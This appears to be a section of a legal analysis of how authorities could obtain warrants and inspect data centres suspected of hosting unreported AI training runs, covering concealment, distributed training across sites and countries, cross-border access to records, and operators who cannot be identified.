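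A court may also exclude one of the signals. The warrant in *Kyllo* was based on a thermal scan, informants' tips and utility bills, and the Supreme Court sent the case back for a lower court to decide whether the tips and bills alone justified the warrant. If a court excluded the heat image in the example, the chance of guilt based on the delivery records alone would be 9 per cent.

The authority should put these error rates in its application, because the judge may not ask for them. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (2025), a study of warrant reviews in Utah, found cases in which the process had clearly failed. UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) reports that judges spent hardly any more time on long applications than on short ones, which suggested to one of the researchers that the judges were only skimming them.

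### Misdescribed work in a known data centre

Satellite images are much less useful once the data centre is known. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. An authority that suspects a false description needs evidence from inside, such as the host's records or a statement from an employee.

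Suppose a customer tells the authority that its 16,000 chips are running weather simulations. Software could look for signs of training, such as an unusually high share of multiply-and-add operations, one of the possible signals Ansari lists. But detecting training would not prove the description false, because forecasters now train AI models to predict the weather. The authority would need evidence about the particular model, such as records showing that the customer had bought a huge collection of text and employed no meteorologists.

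Who received the false description also matters. A customer that lies only to its host may have broken its contract without breaking any law on training runs. If the host then repeats the description to the authority in good faith, the authority has grounds to suspect the customer but not the host.

The authority can often test a description without entering the building. Scher and Thiergart discuss rerunning part of a declared job in a data centre that both sides trust. If the rerun produced the same results and the job accounted for all the chip-hours, there would be little reason to inspect. No such trusted facility exists yet, but the authority could still ask the customer for the job's output. If the customer refused, the authority could use the refusal to help show that less intrusive means had failed.

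If the authority enters, its suspicion covers only that customer. In an earlier case cited in *Pringle*, police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender also searched the customers. The Supreme Court held that being near a suspect is not enough to justify a search. By analogy, a warrant for one customer's racks would not extend to other customers' racks in the same hall.

### Concealment as evidence of a breach

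Where the law requires operators to declare their sites, failing to declare one is a breach, so proving that an undeclared cluster exists proves the breach. Without such a duty, hiding a site is usually lawful, and it is relevant only if it makes some other breach more likely. Developers also have good reasons to hide their sites from thieves and competitors.

The likelihood ratio shows roughly how much concealment adds to the evidence against a site. If 90 per cent of guilty sites and 30 per cent of innocent ones had no company name on the building, the ratio would be 3. For a site that a heat image had already flagged, a missing name would raise the chance of guilt from 17 to 38 per cent. This would strengthen the authority's case but would not justify a criminal search.

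In American law, concealment can also strengthen the owner's privacy claim. In *Dow Chemical*, the Court accepted that Dow expected privacy on the ground, where it had fences and guards, but counted the lack of protection from aerial photography against the company. An operator that screens its cooling equipment may therefore look more suspicious but have a better privacy claim.

Concealment is more clearly relevant to the necessity condition, as the High Court's 2024 ruling on secrecy and destruction suggests. But an authority that uses concealment to satisfy both conditions counts the same fact twice, and an innocent company with a strict security policy could then face forced entry because its building is unmarked.

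To prevent this, a judge could set the concealment aside and ask whether the remaining evidence supports the suspicion. In the example, the heat image and delivery records support it, so the authority could use the concealment to explain why a letter would fail. If the authority needs the concealment to establish the suspicion, it should have separate evidence that records are at risk, such as a false answer to an earlier request.

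A legislature could also attach consequences to a refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues suggest that an authority could presume a violation when a company refuses, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or that the rules could make refusal itself a breach. Making refusal a breach seems fairer in domestic law, because the company would be punished only for what the authority could prove.

### Secret entry and delayed notice

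An authority may want to look inside a suspected site before the operator knows about the investigation. In the United States, a judge can issue a delayed-notice warrant, which lets officers enter secretly and tell the occupier later. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made these warrants available for any federal crime if immediate notice might, for example, lead someone to destroy evidence. Officers must normally notify the occupier within 30 days, but a judge can extend this. By one count, officers used 11,000 of these warrants in 2013, although that figure may include orders for emails and vehicle trackers.

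These warrants could already cover a data centre in a case about smuggled chips or stolen weights, but they are not available for a breach that carries only a regulatory fine. EU inspectors cannot enter secretly under competition law or Article 75a of the AI Act, because they must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection.

A secret visit would let officers count the chips and check their serial numbers without prompting the operator to delete its logs. But they could not question staff or demand passwords without revealing the investigation. Data centres also have cameras and record who opens each door, so officers would usually need the hosting company's help. In 2010, federal investigators in Cleveland hid a search by making an apartment look burgled, but doing the same in a server hall could damage other customers' machines.

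Delayed notice is also poorly suited to stopping a run. A site with ten times the capacity of the example would finish training in 18 days, so with a 30-day delay the operator might learn of the search only after the model was complete. The operator would then have had no chance to challenge the search during the run.

### Intelligence that a judge cannot see

Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among the ways to find hidden data centres, but warn that third parties have difficulty verifying it. Suppose an intelligence agency tells a regulator that a warehouse contains a hidden cluster but will not explain how it knows. Judges often consider warrant applications without the operator present, so keeping the source from the operator is not unusual. But if the agency will not show the evidence to the judge either, the judge cannot assess how reliable it is.

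The regulator could use the intelligence only as a lead, then order satellite images of the warehouse, look for chip deliveries and base its application on what it found. This is usually the best solution, but it can conceal how the investigation began. If the agency obtained the information through an unlawful search, the company might never find out. The regulator should therefore tell the judge that a secret source exists, even if the application does not rely on it.

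If the open evidence is too weak, the judge could read the secret material in private. The UK Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that a magistrate may rely on evidence that the person searched is not allowed to see. In the United States, a special court considers secret applications to search property connected with foreign powers and their agents. This procedure could cover a training run directed by a foreign government, but not an ordinary company's failure to report a run.

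Under *Roquette Frères*, a national judge has to decide without seeing the European Commission's evidence, but the EU courts can still examine it later. If an intelligence agency withheld its material from those courts as well, no judge would check whether the inspection was justified. A law on training runs should require at least one judge to see the material before inspectors enter, with help from a security-cleared expert who can assess whether it points to a hidden cluster.

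## Training spread over many sites and countries

Distributed training is a single training run on networked machines in several places. Inspectors who enter one of those places find only part of the evidence, and the rest may be in another judge's district or another country. Existing search powers can deal with several sites if one known company controls them and they are all in one country. They work much less well when a run crosses borders or has many separate contributors.

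### How distributed training works and how far it has come

Chips in an ordinary data centre exchange results at every training step, so they need very fast connections. In the most common form of distributed training, each site instead trains its own copy of the model for a while, then sends the others a compressed summary of what changed. Every site combines the summaries, updates its copy and starts the next round. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which participants exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them by a factor of more than 146, so ordinary internet connections were fast enough.

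A company can use these methods to link its own campuses, in which case it is the only operator and an authority probably knows where they are. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, then its largest model, on chips in several data centres, but it did not publish the model's parameters or total computation. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run across a dozen sites with 500 times the power of the example site, but Epoch AI expects developers to build much larger single sites first.

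Strangers can also pool their machines to train a model. The Covenant-72B training run had no list of approved participants, so people joined and left as they liked. They earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The organisers expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, so these weren't hobbyists with gaming computers. *Agora* (2026) describes another open run, Pluralis-8B, which lasted from 14 May to 23 June 2026.

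The table lists the main training runs conducted over the internet that have published figures. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads. The operation counts for Psyche Consilience and INTELLECT-1 are estimates based on the standard formula of six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
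| Psyche Consilience (first run) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | about 2.9 × 10^23 |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | about 6 × 10^22 |
| Pluralis-8B | 8 billion | 500 billion | 3.1 × 10^22 |

Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the computation that triggers the EU AI Act's reporting duty, and about a two-hundredth of the computation in the example run. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that training runs over the internet were growing about 20-fold a year in computation. At that rate, they would reach the EU threshold in about a year and the size of the example run in under two. But Epoch AI thinks decentralised developers are unlikely to gather as much computing power as the leading companies this decade. So for the next few years, the largest distributed runs will probably belong to companies whose names and addresses an authority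 already has.

### Whether a threshold counts the run or the site

Suppose the operator in the running example splits its 16,000 chips equally among eight sites and loses no efficiency. Each site then has 2,000 chips and draws about 2.5 megawatts. A law requiring companies to register sites with more than 10,000 chips would cover none of them. Satellite searches might well miss them too, since such searches are reliable only above about 10 megawatts.

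The EU AI Act largely avoids this problem because it counts all the computation used to train a model, wherever it takes place. The run, split equally across eight sites, would pass the threshold of 10^25 operations on day 18, just as it would at a single site. If the law counted each site separately, none would pass the threshold until day 145, and in a run half as large, none would ever pass it.

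California's SB 53 also bases its threshold on the total computation used in a training run. The US executive order on AI in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required reports on training runs above 10^26 operations and, separately, on very large computing clusters in a single data centre.

Counting the whole training run, rather than each site separately, is the better way to decide who must report, but it is harder to enforce because the records at any one site may not show a breach. Ansari compares the problem to financial structuring, in which criminals split a large sum into transactions too small for a bank to report. If an operator split a run evenly among eight cloud providers, each would have records of only an eighth of it, and the providers would have to share information to see the whole run.

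Under American law, banks must add together cash deposits that they know are for the same person on the same day, and splitting deposits to avoid a report, known as structuring, is a crime. A law on training runs could copy both rules. It could require hosts to add up all the machines that one customer rents, including through subsidiaries. It could also make it an offence to split a run to evade the rules, but a conviction would need evidence of that purpose, since a company may use eight sites because no local grid can power all its chips at one.

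A legislature could also set a very low threshold for sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates that distributed training could exceed every current compute threshold without any site being large enough to require registration under existing proposals, though at a much higher cost. The paper recommends registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed. One proposed treaty would require registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, or two ordinary servers.

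*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that lower limits would make tracking chips more difficult and more intrusive. They would also make an unregistered cluster weaker evidence of a serious breach. A duty to register as few as three servers would cover many university departments, and some would forget. A judge should want more evidence than a missing registration before approving forced entry.

### Evidence that leads from one site to the next

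Suppose inspectors lawfully enter the first of the eight sites. The job logs list seven other network addresses, each of which sent an update every 38 minutes for months. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the same interval for INTELLECT-1. The logs are strong evidence that seven other groups of machines took part in the run, but they don't show where those machines are, because an address may belong to a relay or to a cloud company with servers in several cities. The authority would need other evidence, such as the internet provider's customer records, to connect each address to a place.

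If the operator's conduct was a crime, logs showing the machines at an address exchanging updates for months would probably be strong enough evidence even for a criminal search. In the United States, they should amount to probable cause.

Common ownership is much weaker evidence. A company that failed to report a training run at one site may be serving customers with a finished model at another, and in American criminal law, owning both sites would not normally justify a search of the second. EU competition law gives inspectors broader powers. The Commission addresses its decision to a company and can enter any of the company's business premises in the EU without separate grounds for each one, but the inspection must be limited to the suspected breach.

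Many contributors of machines to a pooled run may have broken no law. The duty to report generally falls on the operator, and someone who lends eight chips may not know how many others have joined. It may also be unclear who the operator is, particularly if the participants are anonymous. English and American law both allow searches of premises belonging to people who are not suspects, if evidence is likely to be there. But an order to preserve and hand over the logs would usually be enough, and forced entry would be hard to defend unless the participant refused.

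### Why inspectors need to enter every site at once

If a training run is spread over eight sites, an operator that learns of an inspection at one can delete the logs at the other seven within minutes. Inspectors who visit the sites one after another may therefore find good evidence only at the first. The authority should obtain permission for all eight before it enters any, and have a team ready at each. If it has only enough people for three, it could ask the hosts to copy the records at the other five as the teams enter.

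Sealing one site would not stop the run either. The organisers of Covenant-72B kept slightly more participants active than they needed, so that others could quickly replace anyone who dropped out. With similar software, the operator in the example might continue training at seven-eighths of the original speed. An authority with the power to halt the training would have to use that power at every site, or against whoever coordinated the sites.

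Each participant in the Covenant-72B training run held a full copy of the model, so inspectors could have obtained the weights from any one of them. Pluralis-8B's developers divided the model into stages on different machines, so a single machine would probably have held only part of it. Even with a complete set of weights, inspectors could not reliably tell how many chips had trained the model, or for how long.

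### One warrant for several buildings

Police in England and Wales can sometimes search several places under one warrant. The *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* provides for an "all premises warrant", which covers any premises that a named person occupies or controls, including ones the police have not yet identified. The magistrate must have reasonable grounds for believing that the details of the offence make it necessary to search unlisted premises, and must be satisfied that the police cannot reasonably list them all. A police inspector must give written authorisation before officers enter any unlisted premises.

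This warrant would suit a criminal investigation of a company that trained a model at eight campuses of its own. It would be of little use against a pooled run, because no single person occupies or controls all the sites. In rented space, an operator with a locked hall to itself arguably controls that hall, but a customer with two racks in a shared room probably does not control the room.

The police could also be wrong about who controls a building. In *Khan v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2008), a man under arrest gave officers a false address. They searched the house there at 3 a.m., in front of a family with no apparent connection to him, and found nothing. According to the legal database Casemine, the trial judge awarded the householder £1,250 for trespass.

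The police had relied on a power to search, without a warrant, premises that an arrested person occupies or controls. The Court of Appeal read those words literally, so the officers' belief that the man lived there was not enough. The all premises warrant uses the same words, so the case is a useful analogy, although a warrant may give officers more protection if they make a mistake. Police with an operator's list of its sites should check each one against leases or electricity accounts before forcing entry.

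In the United States, a federal judge can normally authorise searches only within the judge's own district. If the eight sites were in eight districts, prosecutors would need eight warrants, which is laborious but feasible because they can reuse most of the application. Officers generally have 14 days to carry out a warrant, which is enough time to arrange for all eight teams to enter at the same time. An agency that suspected only a regulatory breach would have to apply for administrative warrants in much the same way.

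The federal courts have 94 districts, and the Justice Department argued in 2013 that obtaining 94 warrants at once would be impossible in practice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024). It was concerned about botnets, which are networks of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. In 2016 the courts added two exceptions to the rule on search warrants, as Rule 41(b)(6). They allow a judge to authorise remote searches of computers outside the district in two situations:

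- Someone has used technology to conceal where the computers are.
- The investigation concerns certain hacking offences, and the damaged computers are in five or more districts.

Caldwell, writing for the Justice Department in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*, explained that the exceptions determine only which judge may hear a warrant application. Agents still need probable cause, and the exceptions do not authorise any kind of search that was previously unlawful. They also cover only remote access, so officers cannot use them to enter a building. Rule 41 does let one judge authorise physical searches in other districts in terrorism cases, but that would apply to very few training runs.

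The exception for concealed locations could still help in a criminal case. If an operator hid its clusters behind anonymising software, a judge could let agents search the machines remotely to locate them. The agents could then apply for ordinary warrants in the right districts. The hacking exception would rarely apply, however many districts the run covered, because the owners of the machines in a distributed run have normally agreed to their use. It might apply if the operator had hijacked other people's computers to train the model.

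### Entry in another country

Suppose four of the eight sites are in the United States, three are in Poland and one is in Singapore. In the *Lotus* case in 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice set out the rule of international law that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. A state can still regulate conduct abroad that affects it. The EU can therefore require an American developer to report a run in Texas if the developer plans to sell the model in Europe, but EU officials cannot enter the Texas data centre uninvited. Article 75a of the AI Act also limits the AI Office's inspections to premises in the EU.

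States can agree by treaty to admit foreign inspectors. Otherwise, each country's officials have to enter the sites on their own territory under their own law. Competition authorities already coordinate such inspections. In March 2023, for example, the European Commission consulted its American, British and Swiss counterparts over the inspections of fragrance makers. Cartels are illegal in all those places, but an unreported training run might breach EU law without breaching any law in Singapore, and the authorities there would then have no ground for entry.

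Simultaneous entry is also awkward across time zones. When it is 9 a.m. in Warsaw, it is midnight in California, and American officers need good cause to carry out a search warrant at night. They could argue that they have it because the operator would delete its logs as soon as it heard about the entry in Poland. Or the Polish team could wait until 3 p.m., which is 6 a.m. in California, when the American daytime period begins.

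### Access to records held abroad

Officials who cannot enter a foreign data centre may be able to obtain its records from someone within their jurisdiction. The EU courts are considering the limits of this power in a case about Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners. In April 2024 the Commission inspected the company's Polish and Dutch subsidiaries under the Foreign Subsidies Regulation because it suspected that Chinese subsidies were distorting competition in the EU. The regulation's inspection rules resemble those in competition law. Inspectors asked for the mailboxes of several Chinese employees, and the subsidiaries replied that the emails were on their parent company's servers in China.

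The subsidiaries asked the EU General Court to annul the inspection decision and to suspend it in the meantime. In *Nuctech Warsaw Company Limited and Nuctech Netherlands v Commission* (2024), the court's president refused the suspension. The president reasoned that the Commission must be able to request information from companies outside the EU if their conduct is likely to have a substantial effect on the EU market. Otherwise, companies could defeat investigations by storing their data elsewhere. The subsidiaries had also not explained why they could not open the mailboxes from their own laptops, or shown that they had asked the Chinese authorities for permission to transfer the data.

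The Court of Justice refused a suspension on appeal in March 2025, mainly because the companies had not shown that they would suffer serious and irreparable harm, according to Simmons & Simmons' *FSR and Nuctech* (2026). The refusal does not decide the main case, which the General Court heard in April 2026 but had not ruled on by mid-June. VBB's *EU Foreign Subsidies Regulation (FSR)* (2026), published by the firm that represents Nuctech, describes the dispute as concerning 21 mailboxes. A central question is whether they were "accessible to the entity subject to the inspection", as the regulation requires.

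On 15 May 2026, before the judgment, China's justice ministry ordered organisations and individuals not to assist the EU's investigation of Nuctech. According to AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe into Nuctech*, this was the first use of regulations issued in April to counter foreign interference, and a Commission spokesperson called the requests "standard measures". Xinhua's *China voices opposition to EU's abuse of foreign subsidies rules* (2026) reports that China issued a similar order in August over an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com, in which the Commission had sought information from banks in China.

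The case is only an analogy for training runs, but Simmons & Simmons expects the final ruling to affect other fields, possibly including AI law. If the Commission wins, the AI Office would have a good argument that engineers in a developer's Dublin office must open job logs stored in Texas that they can normally access. A developer could respond by cutting off its European staff's access. If it did this after receiving a request for information, a court might well treat it as obstruction, but it would be harder to object to a restriction that had been in place for years.

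The UK Supreme Court read a different power more narrowly in *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), holding unanimously that the statute did not let the Serious Fraud Office compel a foreign company to produce documents held abroad. The office was investigating the British subsidiary of KBR, an American engineering company that had never itself done business in the United Kingdom. When an executive of the parent came to a meeting in London, officials handed over a notice demanding documents that the parent held outside the country.

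The Supreme Court presumed that British statutes do not apply abroad unless Parliament indicates otherwise. It noted that Parliament had created a system of mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another to collect evidence. A lower court had accepted a looser test based on the company's connection with Britain, but the Supreme Court rejected it as rewriting the statute. The office can, however, require a British company to produce documents that it holds overseas.

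The two cases are easier to reconcile than they look, because the Commission in *Nuctech* made its demands of companies inside the EU that may have been able to open the files, while the notice in *KBR* went to a company outside the United Kingdom. An authority investigating a distributed run should therefore find out which local company can log in to the foreign clusters and address its order to that company. In the United Kingdom, the wording of the particular statute would still matter.

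Authorities can also seek records from the company hosting the training run. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires communications and cloud providers subject to US jurisdiction to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad, when investigators have the appropriate warrant or order. Prosecutors could, for example, require an American cloud company to produce a customer's job logs from its data centre in Poland. The Act applies to companies that provide computing services to the public, so it does not cover a developer that trains only on its own machines.

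The CLOUD Act also allows agreements under which foreign authorities can send orders directly to American providers. The United Kingdom has had one since 2022, which covers serious crimes. British authorities may not use it to target American companies or people in the United States, so it would not help them obtain an American developer's logs.

The EU's e-Evidence Regulation, which has applied since 18 August 2026, lets judicial authorities in one member state order a service provider in another to preserve or produce data, wherever the data is stored. It covers foreign providers that offer services in the EU, which must appoint a representative there. A provider normally has ten days to produce the data, or eight hours in an emergency. Ten days is more than half the length of the training run at a site with ten times the capacity of the example.

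The regulation applies only to criminal proceedings, so the AI Office could not use it to investigate a missing report that leads to a regulatory fine. Police could use it if they suspected an operator of stealing weights. Even then, the regulation may not cover every host. It covers a cloud service only if data storage is a defining part of what the provider offers, and a company that rents out bare machines could argue that it sells computing power, not storage.

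| Legal route | Data held abroad | Entry abroad |
|---|---|---|
| EU inspection of a local subsidiary (*Nuctech*) | Probably, if the subsidiary can open it | No |
| British fraud notice (*KBR*) | Yes from British companies, no from a foreign company like KBR | No |
| CLOUD Act | Yes, from providers under US jurisdiction | No |
| e-Evidence Regulation | Yes, in criminal cases | No |
| Mutual legal assistance | Yes, if the other state agrees | Only by the other state's officers |

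Mutual legal assistance is therefore the only one of these routes that can get anyone into a foreign data centre. Requests are often slow and can take months, so this route would suit an investigation of a finished run better than one in progress. The investigating authority could first use one of the faster routes to preserve the logs.

### One server or host instead of every site

Some distributed runs pass all their updates through one place, and an authority might learn enough there to avoid entering the other sites. Participants in Covenant-72B uploaded their updates to storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and a program called a validator scored the uploads and chose which ones to use. The project was open and published its checkpoints, so nobody would need an inspection to study it, but it shows how much information a run's central records could contain.

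The published settings are enough to estimate how much computation each upload represented:

- 30 steps × 192 sequences × 2,048 tokens ≈ 11.8 million tokens
- 6 × 72.7 billion parameters × 11.8 million tokens ≈ 5.15 × 10^18 operations
- 4.8 × 10^23 ÷ (5.15 × 10^18) ≈ 93,000 uploads for the whole run

An authority that obtained a complete list of accepted uploads could therefore estimate the size of a similar run without inspecting any chips. The storage company's customer records might also help identify the participants. Pluralis-8B's monitoring software was a comparable source, since it tracked how much training data each contributing machine had used.

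For a company with eight campuses, the equivalent is the system where it stores its job logs. If all eight use the same system, inspectors with administrator access at one campus could read the records of the other seven. In British competition cases, a warrant for an office already extends to documents accessible from it. If the other campuses are abroad, the dispute in *Nuctech* is relevant again.

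American botnet cases show when this approach works. The Cyclops Blink botnet, which prosecutors attributed to Russian military intelligence, had a small group of control servers that sent instructions to thousands of infected devices. The Justice Department cut the link by disabling the control servers, without touching the other devices. The Kelihos botnet spread control among the infected computers. Prosecutors obtained many warrants covering those computers and redirected their traffic to a server run by the FBI. A training run without a central coordinator would cause similar difficulties because, as Ansari notes, regulators would have no single point of control to target.

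Central records also have gaps. Cloudflare could see what participants uploaded but not whether their chips were smuggled. A coordinator's list would omit any chips the operator had assigned to a second, undeclared run, and an operator that controlled its own coordinating server could alter the list. Inspectors would still have to visit the sites to check for these problems, though they could start with two or three of the eight and compare the chips there with the records.

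If an independent host's records already show that the run passed the reporting threshold, an authority that only needs to prove that a required report was not filed would probably fail the necessity condition for entering all eight buildings. It would have a stronger case if the records contradicted one another, or if the suspected breach concerned the chips themselves.

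## Operators who cannot be identified

An authority may find a training run without learning who operates it. Whether officials can still enter the site depends largely on whether their power attaches to a place or to a person. A warrant to search a building can be valid without naming a suspect, but an inspection decision addressed to a company must identify that company. Criminal search rules already apply to data centres, while most of the other law in this section is included as an analogy.

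### Powers over places and powers over people

In April 1971, demonstrators at Stanford University's hospital injured nine police officers, who could identify only two of their attackers. The student newspaper, the *Stanford Daily*, published photographs of the clash. Police obtained a warrant and searched its offices for more pictures, although they did not suspect the staff of any crime. They found only photographs the paper had already printed. The newspaper sued, and a lower court held that police should normally use a subpoena if the occupier is not a suspect.

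In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to three that officers need reasonable cause to believe that the evidence is on the property, whoever owns it. The warrant need not name the person who has the evidence. The Court noted that police often use warrants early in an investigation, before they know who committed the crime. Congress later restricted searches of the press, but the rule still covers other innocent occupiers, such as a data centre that has unknowingly rented chips to a thief.

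Under *Zurcher*, a search warrant can be issued without naming a suspect, as long as a crime is suspected. For a regulatory breach, an American agency would need an administrative warrant, which is also issued for a building rather than a person. In England and Wales, a warrant for specified premises works in much the same way, but an "all premises" warrant must name the occupier.

Article 75a of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office inspect only the premises of "the operator concerned", so the Office must know who the operator is. If delivery records pointed to a data hall in Frankfurt and nobody knew whose model was training there, the Office would have no one to address its decision to. It could ask the German authorities whether German law lets them enter premises identified only by location.

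After entering a site, an authority still needs someone to fine, question or order to stop. It would therefore first use its power over the site to identify the operator, and then use its other powers. Inspectors who enter an unattended hall should leave the machines running, because a server may hold its disk encryption key only in memory and lose it when the power goes off.

| Unknown operator | Who can receive an order | Who can consent or refuse | Who can challenge the entry |
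|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer with false details | The host, and the customer through its account | The host for the building, the customer for its encrypted files | The host, and the customer if it comes forward |
| Shell company as tenant | The company, at its registered address | The company's staff, usually not the landlord | The company |
| Customer whose name the host withholds | The host | The host for the building, the customer for its encrypted files | The host, and the customer once it knows |
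| Anonymous participants in a pooled run | Known organisers, storage companies and hosts | Each occupier, for its own premises only | Each participant, for its own machines and data |

### False details and shell companies

Suppose the operator in the running example rented its 16,000 chips under an invented company name. The second access condition in the 1984 Act seems to be met, because the police have nobody to ask for access to the encrypted files. But the operator may still read messages sent to its account, so a judge could ask why the police had not written to it. The police could avoid this argument by relying on the third condition if the host insisted on seeing a warrant.

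A shell company has a real name and address but may have no staff or business of its own. The authority can serve papers at its registered office, which may be only a letterbox. If the hall is locked and nobody replies, the police could rely on the first condition, which applies when they cannot practicably contact anyone entitled to let them in. They should be able to show the judge that they tried to contact the directors, the security company and whoever pays the rent.

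A landlord who has a key normally cannot consent to an inspection on the tenant's behalf, because a lease normally gives the tenant control of the space. The US Supreme Court held in 1961 that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a tenant's house. The landlord can still help identify the operator by supplying the lease, the bank details and a contact number.

A shell company can also mislead an authority about who the operator is. If the shell only leases the data hall while another company directs the training, an inspection decision that names the shell as operator is open to challenge. Registers of company owners help in some countries. British companies have to name the people who control them, but in March 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from having to report their owners.

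### A host that withholds the name

An authority has more options if the host knows who the customer is but refuses to say. In the United States, federal law lets agencies with subpoena powers demand a customer's name, address and payment details from communications and cloud providers without telling the customer. In England, police can ask a judge to order the host to produce its records. A private claimant, such as a developer whose weights were stolen, can ask a court to order an innocent host to identify the wrongdoer.

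*Zurcher* would let American police search the host's offices instead, if they had probable cause. A search would be excessive if the host merely wanted a court order before naming a customer. It would be easier to justify if the host seemed likely to warn the customer.

A legislature could make it an offence for a host not to name its customer, as British law does for the keeper of a car who refuses to name the driver. But even a conviction does not guarantee a name. In *Cameron v Liverpool Victoria Insurance Co Ltd* (2019), a car's keeper had been convicted of this offence after a crash in 2013, and the driver was still unknown when the case reached the UK Supreme Court. A law on training runs could go further and treat an uncooperative host as the operator, so that the host would have to report the run itself or pay the fine. The law should exempt a host that had checked its customer properly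 and been deceived, since penalising it would be unfair.

### Anonymous participants in a pooled run

When contributors pool their machines for a training run, the authority may know the project's name and website but not who the contributors are. Neither the organiser nor any contributor can consent to a search of someone else's premises, so the authority needs separate grounds to enter each building.

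Storage companies and blockchain records are better places to start. If participants earn rewards in cryptocurrency, investigators can trace a payment to an exchange that has checked the recipient's identity. That recipient may be an innocent contributor, so the authority should first look for whoever chose the model and set the training schedule.

English civil courts have sometimes let claimants sue known wrongdoers both personally and as representatives of associates the claimants cannot identify, as the UK Supreme Court noted in its summary of *Cameron*. An authority might try this against a known organiser, but it would work poorly if the unidentified contributors had done nothing unlawful, because their interests would then differ from the organiser's.

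### Orders against persons unknown

English courts can also make orders against "persons unknown", and have done so against hackers and blackmailers. *Cameron* limits this practice. An unidentified driver had hit Bianca Cameron's car. She knew the other car's registration number, but its insurance policy was in the name of a man who the insurer believed did not exist. The insurer had to pay only if a court gave judgment against the driver, so Cameron tried to sue the driver by description.

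39 Essex Chambers' *Cameron (Respondent) v Liverpool Victoria Insurance Co Limited (Appellant)* (2019) reports that the UK Supreme Court unanimously refused to let a claimant sue an unidentified hit-and-run driver. The court distinguished people whose names are unknown from people nobody can identify at all. Squatters can be identified by the building they occupy, so a claimant can deliver papers there and know they have reached the right people. Most hit-and-run drivers cannot be identified in this way, and a court cannot normally hear a case against someone who cannot, even in principle, be served with papers.

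An operator with an active cloud account is probably closer to a squatter, because a message sent through the account would reach whoever controls it, and "the person controlling this account" is a fairly precise description. Once the operator has closed the account and taken the weights elsewhere, it is more like the driver. An authority that wants such an order should therefore apply while the run is in progress.

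A pooled run poses a further difficulty because new people can join after the court has made its order. The UK Supreme Court dealt with a similar problem in *Wolverhampton City Council and others v London Gypsies and Travellers and others* (2023). Between 2015 and 2020, 38 local authorities or groups of authorities obtained injunctions against unauthorised camps on their land. By the time an authority had started proceedings against the people in a camp, they had often left and others had arrived. The injunctions therefore covered "newcomers", who had not yet done or threatened anything unlawful.

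The Court held unanimously that judges may make such orders, but only if there is a compelling need that no other remedy adequately meets. The applicant must advertise the application, display the order prominently at the site and tell the court anything a newcomer might say against the order. The order must not last too long or cover too wide an area, and anyone affected may ask the court to change or cancel it. While in force, the order binds anyone who has notice of it, according to Local Government Lawyer.

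By analogy, a court could forbid anyone from deleting the logs of a named pooled run or contributing chips to it, and have notice of the order posted on the page where participants register. The authority would need a legal right or duty to enforce, but the United Kingdom has no law requiring anyone to report a training run. For now, the authority could seek an order only on other grounds, such as unlawful use of personal data. Many participants would also live abroad, where an English order might have little practical effect.

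An injunction would not get inspectors into a building, and a private search order is useless if the defendant is unknown and absent. The authority would still need a warrant that permits force.

### Notice and challenge when the operator is absent

When police in England and Wales search premises and nobody in charge is present, they must leave a copy of the warrant in a prominent place. American officers may also leave a copy at the site, and after a remote search they must make reasonable efforts to reach the person affected, by electronic means if necessary. At a rented data centre, the host's technicians will see a copy left in the server hall, but the customer may never see it. Once officials have secured the records, they should also send the notice through the customer's account.

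An operator challenging the search usually has to show that its own rights are at stake, and may have to reveal its identity to do so. American courts have disagreed about whether someone who rents a room under a false name keeps a right to privacy there. The host can object to the search of its own building, but it may not know enough about the training run to dispute the grounds for suspicion.

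Some of the safeguards in *Wolverhampton* would be useful here. The authority could be required to tell the judge the absent operator's likely defence, such as that the chips were serving a finished model. A judge could also appoint an independent lawyer to argue against the application, as the High Court had Naina Patel do in the dispute over searches of homes. The time limit for a challenge should start when the operator learns of the search, but a fixed final date would stop it from reopening the case years later by claiming it never saw the notice.

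### From data to a person

Investigators who have no suspect often start from data about the event and work back to a person. Police did this after an armed man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Virginia in 2019. Video appeared to show the robber using a phone, so they obtained a geofence warrant, which required Google to find phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous data on 19 users. The officers chose nine for a closer look and then three for identification, including Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged.

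In June 2026, the US Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that obtaining this location data was a search. The majority rejected the government's arguments that two hours of data revealed little and that Chatrie had shared it voluntarily with Google. It reasoned that even a short record can show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and that people do not really choose to share their movements just by using ordinary phone services. The Court left the question of whether the warrant was valid to the appeals court.

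Under the decision, police who have found a hidden cluster and want to know who works there would need a warrant, except in an emergency, to obtain the location history of phones inside the building. They could still watch the entrance from the street without one. Google can no longer answer geofence warrants, because since July 2025 it has stored location history on users' own devices.

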